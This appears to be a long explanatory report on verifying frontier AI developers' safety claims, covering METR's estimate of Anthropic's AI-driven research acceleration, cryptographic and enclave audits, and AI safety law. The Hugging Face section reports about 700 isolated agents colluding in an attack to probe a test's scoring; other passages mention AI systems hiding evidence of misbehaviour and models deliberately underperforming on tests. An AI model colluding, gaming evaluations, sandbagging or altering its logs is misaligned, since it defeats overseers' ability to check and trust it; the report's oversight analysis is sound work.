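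METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, such as coding problems with a clear right answer. METR says it may be too high because it relies on such tasks, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may also be too low, since some growth rates had recently risen further and the index has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world impact. The team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, though most members accepted the estimate of roughly two.

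### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it. METR thought these causes were probably important in late 2025 but didn't explain why the faster pace had lasted. Its best guess was that the use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though it stressed how uncertain this was.

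Some of the public evidence for this is that the faster progress began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers also told METR how they used Claude, and one described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." The researchers said that AI mostly assisted humans but was beginning to contribute on its own.

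AI's share of the acceleration matters if the threshold counts only the part AI caused. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, it added 0.72 and alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is below the threshold. For AI alone to double the pace at that share, the total would have to be 2.25 times the old pace. METR's interval includes that figure, but its central estimate is lower.

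This calculation is rough, because the causes probably reinforce each other. For example, a new research method may be worth more if AI can run all the experiments it requires. But the calculation shows that two people could accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because they read the policy differently.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no strong evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or improvements in algorithms would stop progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as it received more information. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and said the report had changed his mind considerably. According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either,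 so it doesn't seem to have set out to find this result.

### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

On 5 November, alongside its main findings, METR published a separate review of the August risk report. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what METR called Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a post quoted by thezvi that, from her reading of the report and the policy, the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

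"Plausibly" is about as strong a verdict as the test scores could support. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, so the scores alone can't show whether Anthropic was above or below it. If critics must prove that Anthropic is above the threshold, it could be there for months before anyone could establish it. Requiring Anthropic to prove that it is below seems more appropriate for an early warning, which isn't much use after the event. Under that rule, a plausible case that Anthropic has crossed the threshold should be enough to require the protections.

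The review also appeared sixteen weeks after the date it covered. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about seven months. By then it had also finished training at least two more models. An annual audit may be fine for a company whose products change slowly, but this review was partly out of date when it appeared, even though it took only eleven weeks.

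In an early version of the prospectus for its planned public share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, it filed an amendment saying it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes Anthropic's explanation that this determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what current models had done.

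The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that Anthropic was uncertain but didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the whole company. Still, a customer who read only the system card would have got a different impression from an investor who read the prospectus.

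Anthropic deserves some credit for acting before a model had conclusively crossed the threshold. But in its explanation, it doesn't address METR's point that the July models might already have crossed it. If they had, Anthropic should have had the stronger security and monitoring in place about four months earlier. When Rodriguez wrote, the company had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

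Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the policy, had responded to METR on the day its report came out. He said many of its conclusions matched his own and METR had been completely free to reach them. He also promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's own analysis, its position under the policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security. At the end of November, Anthropic announced the 14-day wait before using new models for research and the delay in training its next model. These measures would slow the process METR had described, but they don't provide the security or monitoring that Anthropic had planned to have by this point.

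Critics also saw a contradiction in Anthropic's behaviour. On 12 September, a month into METR's visit, Dario Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, while Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before. The two aren't strictly inconsistent, since a company can want everyone to slow down without wanting to do so alone. But the public got an independent figure for Anthropic's speed from METR's report, not from Amodei's essay.

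### A verdict without most of the evidence

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for the report's conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version.

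This is a big change from the pilot review a year earlier, when Anthropic redacted a few technical details and METR could say that the rest of the case was public. In November, METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. METR took the estimate of twofold acceleration more seriously because of the redacted evidence, so readers of the public version had less reason to believe the estimate than METR did.

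Six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. She accepts that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should be able to read a report and form their own view on hard scientific questions, without having to rely on the evaluators' judgment. If evaluators publish only their conclusions, it is hard to tell a careful evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

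She also thinks publishing evidence would bring in scientists who don't work for AI companies and have much less to gain from moving fast. It would also let companies learn about safety from each other. Sharing detailed information with competitors in private is socially and legally awkward, so companies mostly learn from each other's public reports, which are often too general to help much in practice.

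McCandlish defends the redactions as a way to keep a roadmap from competitors, while Cotra wants competitors to learn from the evidence. They are mostly talking about different evidence, though. Cotra's examples are ways of training models to behave well and of monitoring them, which it is good for competitors to copy. If they copied a method that doubled the speed of research, the risks METR was worried about would get worse, as McCandlish says.

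McCandlish therefore has a good argument for withholding the methods that make Anthropic's research faster, but a much weaker one for withholding how much faster the research has become. A competitor can't work out how to achieve the speedup from the figure 1.97. It might invest more in AI-assisted research after seeing the figure, but it already had reason to do so because METR had publicly concluded that the acceleration was roughly twofold. Anthropic could probably have disclosed more about the size of the effect, and about whether its security had kept up, without revealing its methods.

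Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the redacted material was really a roadmap. METR saw the material but can't describe much of it. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but thought they were acceptable if the report couldn't be released without them. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that somebody with no stake in the company could read everything.

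Cotra also doubts that evaluators should spend most of their time verifying companies' claims. She thinks these claims are usually too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would prefer evaluators to produce new evidence as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about the risks and looking for ways to test them.

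The August report supports her. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the July models was low, but nobody has defined "low" precisely enough for METR to test. METR could check the more precise claim, "less than a factor of 2", but almost any acceleration below that threshold would fit it. METR learned much more by asking how fast Anthropic was progressing than it could have by checking whether that claim was true.

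Companies can make verification more useful by writing more specific claims. If Anthropic had said in August that its best estimate was 1.97 and explained how it would calculate the figure, METR could have confirmed or corrected it in public. Evaluators could also ask for a claim like this before they agree to review a report.

### The Hugging Face investigation

By contrast, METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, published on 26 August, studied a specific past event, and the agents involved had left a large record of what they did and said. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

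METR also assessed the agents' motive and concluded that they seemed mainly interested in how the scoring system of OpenAI's test worked, rather than in finding the answers so that they could cheat. This judgement is less certain than a count of messages, but it matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers more carefully might not help much against agents that are trying to learn how they are marked.

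Hugging Face had discovered the attack independently, so the basic facts didn't depend on OpenAI's word. Anthropic's acceleration had no victim to report it and no outside party with its own records, which made METR's access to the company much more important. METR also published far more of its reasoning about the attack. Cotra says METR described its method but not its code or prompts, presumably the instructions it gave to AI models that helped sort through the records. She thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can, which nobody at METR could say about the November report.

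The difference has other causes besides Anthropic's reluctance. An account of how agents misbehaved doesn't help a competitor build better models, and OpenAI had less to gain from secrecy once the attack was public. It is probably easier for a company to be open about a past failure than about research it expects to be very profitable.

In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. It recommended that companies protect the tools that record what their AI systems do as carefully as any other critical part of their security. If an AI system can alter those records, an evaluator with full access to them could still miss what it did.

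## Can a claim be proved without revealing the weights?

A developer can prove that a particular model got a particular score without showing anyone the weights. Researchers have built several systems for this, and in 2026 one of them tested a commercial closed model. It is much harder to prove what a company didn't do, such as train another model in secret.

### Hashes, proofs and enclaves

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A developer that publishes the hash of its weights therefore can't later claim to have meant a different model. Outsiders can't work back from the string to the weights.

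Hashes could already settle some smaller disputes cheaply. OpenAI said it had pre-registered thresholds for judging gpt-oss but didn't share them. If it had published a hash of them before the tests, it could have revealed them later and shown that it hadn't moved them. (It would have needed to mix in a secret random number, or anyone could have hashed every plausible threshold until one matched.)

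A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers that went into it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) represents the calculation as a grid of numbers linked by simple rules. For example, if the calculation is how many times 5 goes into 17, the grid contains the answer, 3, and the remainder, 2. The rules require that 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 and that the remainder is less than 5.

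The prover then encodes the grid as polynomials, which makes errors easy to catch. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so a check at one point picked at random from a trillion would miss a false calculation at most one time in a billion. Real systems pick from a far larger range and add randomness so that the check reveals nothing about the hidden numbers.

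A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, measures the software that loads, and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This signed measurement, called an attestation, lets someone far away confirm which program is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use enclaves to protect fingerprint checks and cryptographic keys.

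Enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs, but they require trusting the company that made the chip. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when people want to rely only on cryptography, and enclaves when they are willing to trust hardware.

### One test, step by step

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that scores above 40 per cent on a secret biology test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol that would let it prove a score, which works roughly like this:

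1. The developer publishes a hash of its weights.
2. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test questions and the marking program, and the evaluator publishes a hash of both.
3. An enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect. It creates a fresh encryption key and issues an attestation that the key belongs to it. The developer and evaluator check this, encrypt their files and send them in.
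4. The enclave checks the files against the hashes, runs the test and releases only the total score.
5. The enclave signs a statement linking the score to the hashes, which goes into a public log.
6. When customers use the product, it runs in another enclave, which stops if the weights don't match the hash. Each answer comes with an attestation.

Every step depends on an assumption:

| Step | Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
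|---|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | Nobody can make two models with the same hash | The developer tests one model and sells another |
| Committing to the test | Someone competent and independent has examined it | A worthless test produces an impressive certificate |
| Loading the enclave | The chip is secure and its maker honest | Someone steals the weights or the test, or forges a score |
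| Running the test | The enclave isolates both sides' programs and releases only the score | The marking program smuggles out weights, or the model's code changes its own mark |
| Publishing the score | Every result reaches the log | The developer repeats the test and keeps the best score |
| Serving the model | The product runs in an enclave and users check the attestations | The developer quietly substitutes another model |

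Security researchers have broken enclaves several times, such as by observing side effects of the encryption or by giving a processor false information about its memory layout. An attestation identifies the software version, so people can reject results from a version with a known flaw. Schnabl and his co-authors suggest running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. But this also gives thieves more chances to steal the weights, because breaking any one of the enclaves could leak them.

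Schnabl and colleagues leave attacks that only block messages out of their analysis, so whoever runs the computer could presumably keep an embarrassing score out of the public log. The remedy, as with ordinary audits, is for the developer to announce each test before anyone knows the result.

Most customers can't use the last step yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large services for running AI models, offers answers with enclave attestations through its programming interface. Statistical tests can't replace attestations for closed models, because comparing the served model with the tested one requires a trusted copy of the tested model.

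*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) suggests instead that users could challenge the developer to produce a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gives the answer they received. If each challenge cost users $50 and one in 20 exposed a substitute model, a $1,000 reward for each exposure would cover their costs. However, a successful proof shows only that the committed model could have given the answer. The developer might have used a cheaper model at the time.

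### Keeping the test secret too

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, criticize most work on private audits for protecting only the developer. They say a mutual privacy problem exists when each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. An evaluator may need the model's internals or a version without safeguards. The developer may want to check that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, but the simplest way is to watch the evaluator work, which would reveal the test.

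Evaluators have good reasons to hide their tests. A model trained on the questions can score well without the ability they are meant to measure. Tests of weapons knowledge may also be dangerous to circulate. Even a developer that knows only the scoring method can improve the score without improving anything else. Volkswagen's software detected the official emissions test from details such as the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had been running. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when someone is testing its model.

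Most evaluators send their questions through the developer's own interface and have to trust that the developer isn't recording them. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test created a separate "semi-private" set of questions for commercial models because of this risk. Zero-knowledge systems don't necessarily remove it. Bucknall and his co-authors point out that South's and Waiwitlikhit's methods both let the developer see the whole audit.

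An enclave can keep both the model's weights and the test questions secret. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first live use of such a system to test a proprietary model on a closed benchmark. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 chip. MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks, supplied one set of private questions. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied another, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute also took part in the project.

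This is a real advance, because it used a commercial model and outside evaluators supplied the tests. But Flash Lite is a small, cheap model, and Google had relatively little to hide about it. Google's cloud business also hosted the enclave. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the H100 doesn't encrypt its graphics memory, so the evaluators still had to trust Google not to mount a difficult physical attack on its own machines.

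Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to secret tests. One is that nobody can judge the quality of a test they can't see. The other is that developers know their models best and could help evaluators who shared their methods. Anthropic made the second point after METR, then called ARC, tested one of its models. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model than have them share their methods, even if the evaluators waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows. They also suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators.

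Hashes partly address the first objection. When an evaluator retires a test, it can publish the questions, and anyone can confirm that they match the hash from the original audit. That wouldn't work for questions about building weapons, which might never be safe to publish, so a government body would probably have to examine those.

### How close the systems are to frontier scale

South's and Schnabl's systems prove test scores. Waiwitlikhit's can also prove facts about the training data, as can a method that needs less computation, from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). For comparison, the largest open-weight models have a trillion or more parameters (weights), and the leading closed models are probably roughly similar in size.

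| System | Model tested | Time or cost | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Language model with 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes to prove one run of the model | Cryptography and its initial setup |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Image classifiers with a few million parameters | 48 seconds to 5.5 minutes per training image, depending on precision | Cryptography |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed | 1.8 tokens a second, against 202 on a graphics chip | Amazon's hardware |
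| Choi and colleagues | Language models with up to 1 billion parameters | New tests add 1.3% to the computing cost of training | A verifier who sees the data and weights |

South's language model had to run once for each token (a word or part of one), and each run needed its own proof. Proving 100 one-token answers would have taken more than three days on one machine, though several machines could share the work. The system also depends on secret random numbers used to set it up, and anyone who kept them could undermine its security. Many people contributed to those numbers, and the setup is secure if at least one of them destroyed their part.

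Zero-knowledge proofs have since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a later system, zkLLM, takes about six and a half minutes to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. That model is 28,000 times the size of South's language model, and the proof takes a seventh of the time, though the comparison is loose because the setups differed. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it checks just part of the calculation and reveals some of the weights.

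*NanoZK* (2026) instead splits the proof by layer so many machines can work on it at once. It reports proof sizes for layers up to 768 numbers wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still describes zero-knowledge proofs as "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters.

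Enclaves are much closer to being practical. Schnabl's prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as running on a graphics chip, mostly because it used ordinary processors. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times seems to leave out the enclave's share.) A million-token test would take about six days, compared with less than an hour and a half on the graphics chip.

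The prototype also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51 per cent on a general knowledge test, while the version on the graphics chip scored 59 per cent. Underestimating a model's abilities is a particular problem when testing for dangerous ones, because it makes the full model look safer than it is.

Newer hardware removes most of these problems. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), enclaves on NVIDIA's H100 generation ran heavy calculations at close to normal speed, and enclaves on its newer Blackwell chips can span up to eight of them. Eight of the largest together have about two terabytes of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. The protection covers the chips' memory and the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But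 users can't yet get an attestation for the software that routes data between the chips. Testing a frontier model in an enclave now looks like an engineering job a willing developer could take on, while a zero-knowledge proof at that scale still needs research.

### Proving what went into a model

Training involves a huge number of steps, many of them random, so *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls it substantially harder to prove than a single run of a finished model. In Waiwitlikhit's system, the developer first commits to its training data, then proves that training on this data produced the committed weights. The developer can also answer questions about the data without showing it.

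For example, a copyright holder could ask whether anything in the data closely resembles their pictures. Checking 1,020 images of flowers this way cost $108, or about ten cents each. At that price, checking a billion items would cost $100 million, and larger models would cost more per item. The method also reveals the model's architecture and doesn't detect deliberately poisoned data.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it does not prove a complete training run. It estimates proving times by adding up measurements of individual operations on synthetic data.

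Choi's method saves money but doesn't provide mathematical certainty. The developer hands over its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. A model does unusually well on text it has just seen, so the verifier can test the developer's account of when it used each text. If the developer says it used certain text between the tenth and eleventh copies, the eleventh should do much better on that text than the tenth. The hash of the whole dataset determines the order of the data, so the developer can't invent a convenient order afterwards.

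In experiments on GPT-2, this method could detect when a developer joined two training runs together or skipped some of the claimed data. Extra data was harder to detect because the verifier had to find the suspicious stretch of training and repeat it, and small additions could be missed. This is a serious gap for safety commitments, because the biology papers that a developer promises to leave out may be a tiny fraction of the data.

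Choi and colleagues also say their method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, the kind of training that METR is assessing at OpenAI. And the verifier has to see the developer's most valuable secrets. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) suggests avoiding this by having an enclave repeat sampled blocks of the training and compare the results with hashes recorded during the original training.

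### Checking a promise to slow down

Proving that a company kept a promise to delay training, like the one Anthropic made in November, requires evidence that the training didn't happen. The best evidence may come from the chips, since training a frontier model takes many of them for weeks or months. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a three-part system. Software on each AI chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory. The company would keep records of its training runs that could account for every snapshot. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

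Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a forbidden run used 1 per cent of a company's chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5 per cent chance of missing it. This assumes that every chip in the run holds a snapshot that reveals the run.

A company could also account for all its computing power. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and promises not to train a new model for six weeks. It has about 101 million chip-hours available in that time. If it proves that 95 million went to serving customers and running small experiments, a hidden training run can have used at most 6 million. But the company might have rented chips elsewhere, which is why Shavit's plan includes tracking chips.

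Parts of this system don't exist yet. Shavit presents his plan as a list of problems to solve, and points out that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates checking training records as needing research and development. It gives the same rating to FlexHEG, a proposal to seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with an extra processor that keeps count of the chip's work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips, but it doesn't try to find clusters that the company hasn't declared.

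Even a perfect measure of training compute would miss other ways to speed up AI development. METR was confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Anthropic could probably have kept to a limit on that growth and still doubled its pace. Checking that Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for research would also require tamper-proof records of how people used them.

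### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a model scored 30 per cent on a biology test is only as informative as the test. South and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, serve exactly that model and pass every check. The proof would be just as valid if the model had recognised the test and deliberately done badly. If the product has filters in front of the model, the developer would have to commit to those separately.

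A hash also doesn't show how many models a company has. A developer could prove a good score for every model it sells while using a more dangerous one internally. To rule out other models, outsiders would need something like Shavit's complete record of the company's chips, or people inside the company with permission to investigate.

Enclaves can enforce a few promises automatically. For example, a developer could set up its product so that the enclave runs only models with a passing score in the public log. But the developer would still have its own copy of the weights and could run the model on an ordinary computer if its managers changed their minds.

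## Can law and employees hold a developer to its word?

A promise on a company's website usually isn't enforceable. Most people who read it have no contract with the company, and courts seldom treat a general statement of intentions as binding. This began to change in January 2026, when California started requiring the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But developers still write most of the rules they have to follow, and the state may need a document or an insider to discover a violation.

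### Laws that turn promises into duties

California's SB 53 applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer can change its framework but must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

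GovAI points out that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act built on voluntary frameworks. The laws therefore mainly change what happens after a breach.

| Law | Main duty | Who can check | Largest penalty | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The Attorney General, by investigating | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
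| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the serious risks of the most capable models | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

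SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. California passed further laws on AI auditing in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit would help with SB 53's biggest weakness, which is that nobody from the state routinely inspects developers. An Attorney General with no reason to suspect a breach is unlikely to investigate.

The American penalties are also very small for companies of this size. Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* cites a report that OpenAI's revenue was running at $25 billion a year by the end of February 2026. At that rate, OpenAI took in $1 million about every 21 minutes. A fine of 3 per cent of that revenue would be $750 million, a significant sum even for OpenAI. The bad publicity from losing a case would probably hurt a developer more than California's fine, and each further violation would increase the total.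 But the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company that expects to profit from a breach.

The EU also differs from California in that its AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most capable models whatever they have promised. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet those duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, report to the Commission on each model and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

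Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models itself or through experts it appoints, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. It could in principle get the logs and internal records that outsiders usually can't. These powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of how willing the Commission is to use them against a large American company.

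### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

The United States has no equivalent federal law. The nearest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require model cards, risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

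The audits are the most important part of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that an independent organisation would have to judge whether a developer's safety measures were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. An auditor could therefore fail a developer that had followed a weak framework perfectly. The government would license the auditors and could revoke a licence if their work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long campaigned for this approach, supports the bill but wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

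OpenAI supports the audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill. Critics of the wider package the bill came from object mainly to a provision that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be federalised (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That could be an improvement if strong federal audits replaced California's small fines. If Congress weakened the audits but kept the override, fewer of developers' promises might be enforceable than now.

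In mid-September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the parts of the package in time for a floor vote in December. Saxena reports that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took much less time because it isn't a law. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so a judge couldn't punish a company under it for dismissing its auditor.

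Still, the accord could have an indirect legal effect. If a company falsely told customers that it complied with the accord, a regulator could treat the statement as deceptive.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its own framework required. These are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

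Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests and that its Safety Advisory Group had judged the model to lack it.

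OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify this in the system card published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

Outsiders could read the framework and the system card, but they couldn't inspect the safeguards or most of the evidence about autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on other tests as proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also describes the new model as capable of "long-running tasks". A model may work for a long time with a person steering it, so this description doesn't contradict OpenAI's conclusion, but it does make the conclusion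 less obvious.

The ambiguity in OpenAI's own wording makes a prosecution much harder to win. Suppose the Attorney General has an 80 per cent chance of proving that the safeguards were missing. If the framework plainly required them for every High model, the chance of winning would also be 80 per cent. But suppose there is only a 50 per cent chance that a court accepts the Midas Project's reading and, if it doesn't, a 20 per cent chance of proving long-range autonomy. The chance of winning then falls to 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 48 per cent.

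Judges treat unclear texts differently depending on the kind of case. In a contract dispute, they often read an ambiguous term against whoever wrote it. When a law imposes a punishment, they are more inclined to give the accused the benefit of the doubt. A safety framework under SB 53 has features of both, since a company writes it and the state punishes breaches. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A developer that sincerely adopted a plausible reading of its own framework might therefore avoid liability on that charge too.

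California's Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. That is normal for prosecutors, so the office's silence isn't evidence for either side. The Midas Project's reading seems more natural if the framework's requirement mentioned only cybersecurity. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the text before the release, which SB 53 would have allowed provided it published the change and its reasons.

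### The incentive to promise less

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 requires so little that violating it is especially embarrassing. A company can comply by adopting almost any safety plan it likes, changing it when necessary and describing it honestly. The law requires the plan to cover certain subjects, such as thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but mostly lets the developer decide how strict to be.

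This rewards cautious wording. Suppose one developer promises to run ten specific tests before every release and runs nine, while another promises to run "appropriate" tests and runs three. The first has probably broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the first ran three times as many tests. Lawyers at both companies would presumably recommend the vaguer wording next time.

Developers can also keep ambitious promises out of the legally enforceable document. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists the Frontier Compliance Framework it published for SB 53 alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says the legal framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and that much of it grew out of practices the company already followed. A company may have a good reason to keep two documents, since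 it can then experiment with a voluntary policy without risking a fine every time it changes the policy. But anyone relying on a particular promise needs to check which document it is in.

Letting developers promise less fits GovAI's preference for honesty about constraints, but legal liability also discourages promises they could have kept. A minimum standard reduces this problem because developers can't avoid it by wording their commitments carefully. The EU Act and the FRONTIER Act are both attempts to set such a standard. But deciding what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable would be much harder than checking whether a company ran ten tests.

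### Misleading customers

Consumer-protection law applies to promises that no AI statute covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Claims about current practice are the easiest to enforce. If a developer says it tests every model before release, the FTC can demand the test records. OpenAI's pledge to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to controlling superintelligent AI would be harder to enforce, because it concerned future spending, left the annual amount unclear, and probably didn't influence many people's choice of chatbot.

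The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. For example, Facebook agreed to an order in 2011 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. An eight-year wait for a penalty is long in an industry where a model can be obsolete within months.

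On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had been under way for weeks. The FTC can compel companies to hand over internal documents, so it may be able to compare what they told the public with what they did, even if it never publishes most of what it finds. The inquiry isn't evidence that any of them broke the law.

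### Misleading investors

Securities law is stricter about false statements, at least when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue if the registration statement is materially false or misleading, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. American law's special protection for companies' forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. But courts tend to dismiss suits over vaguely optimistic statements, which gives companies another reason to be vague.

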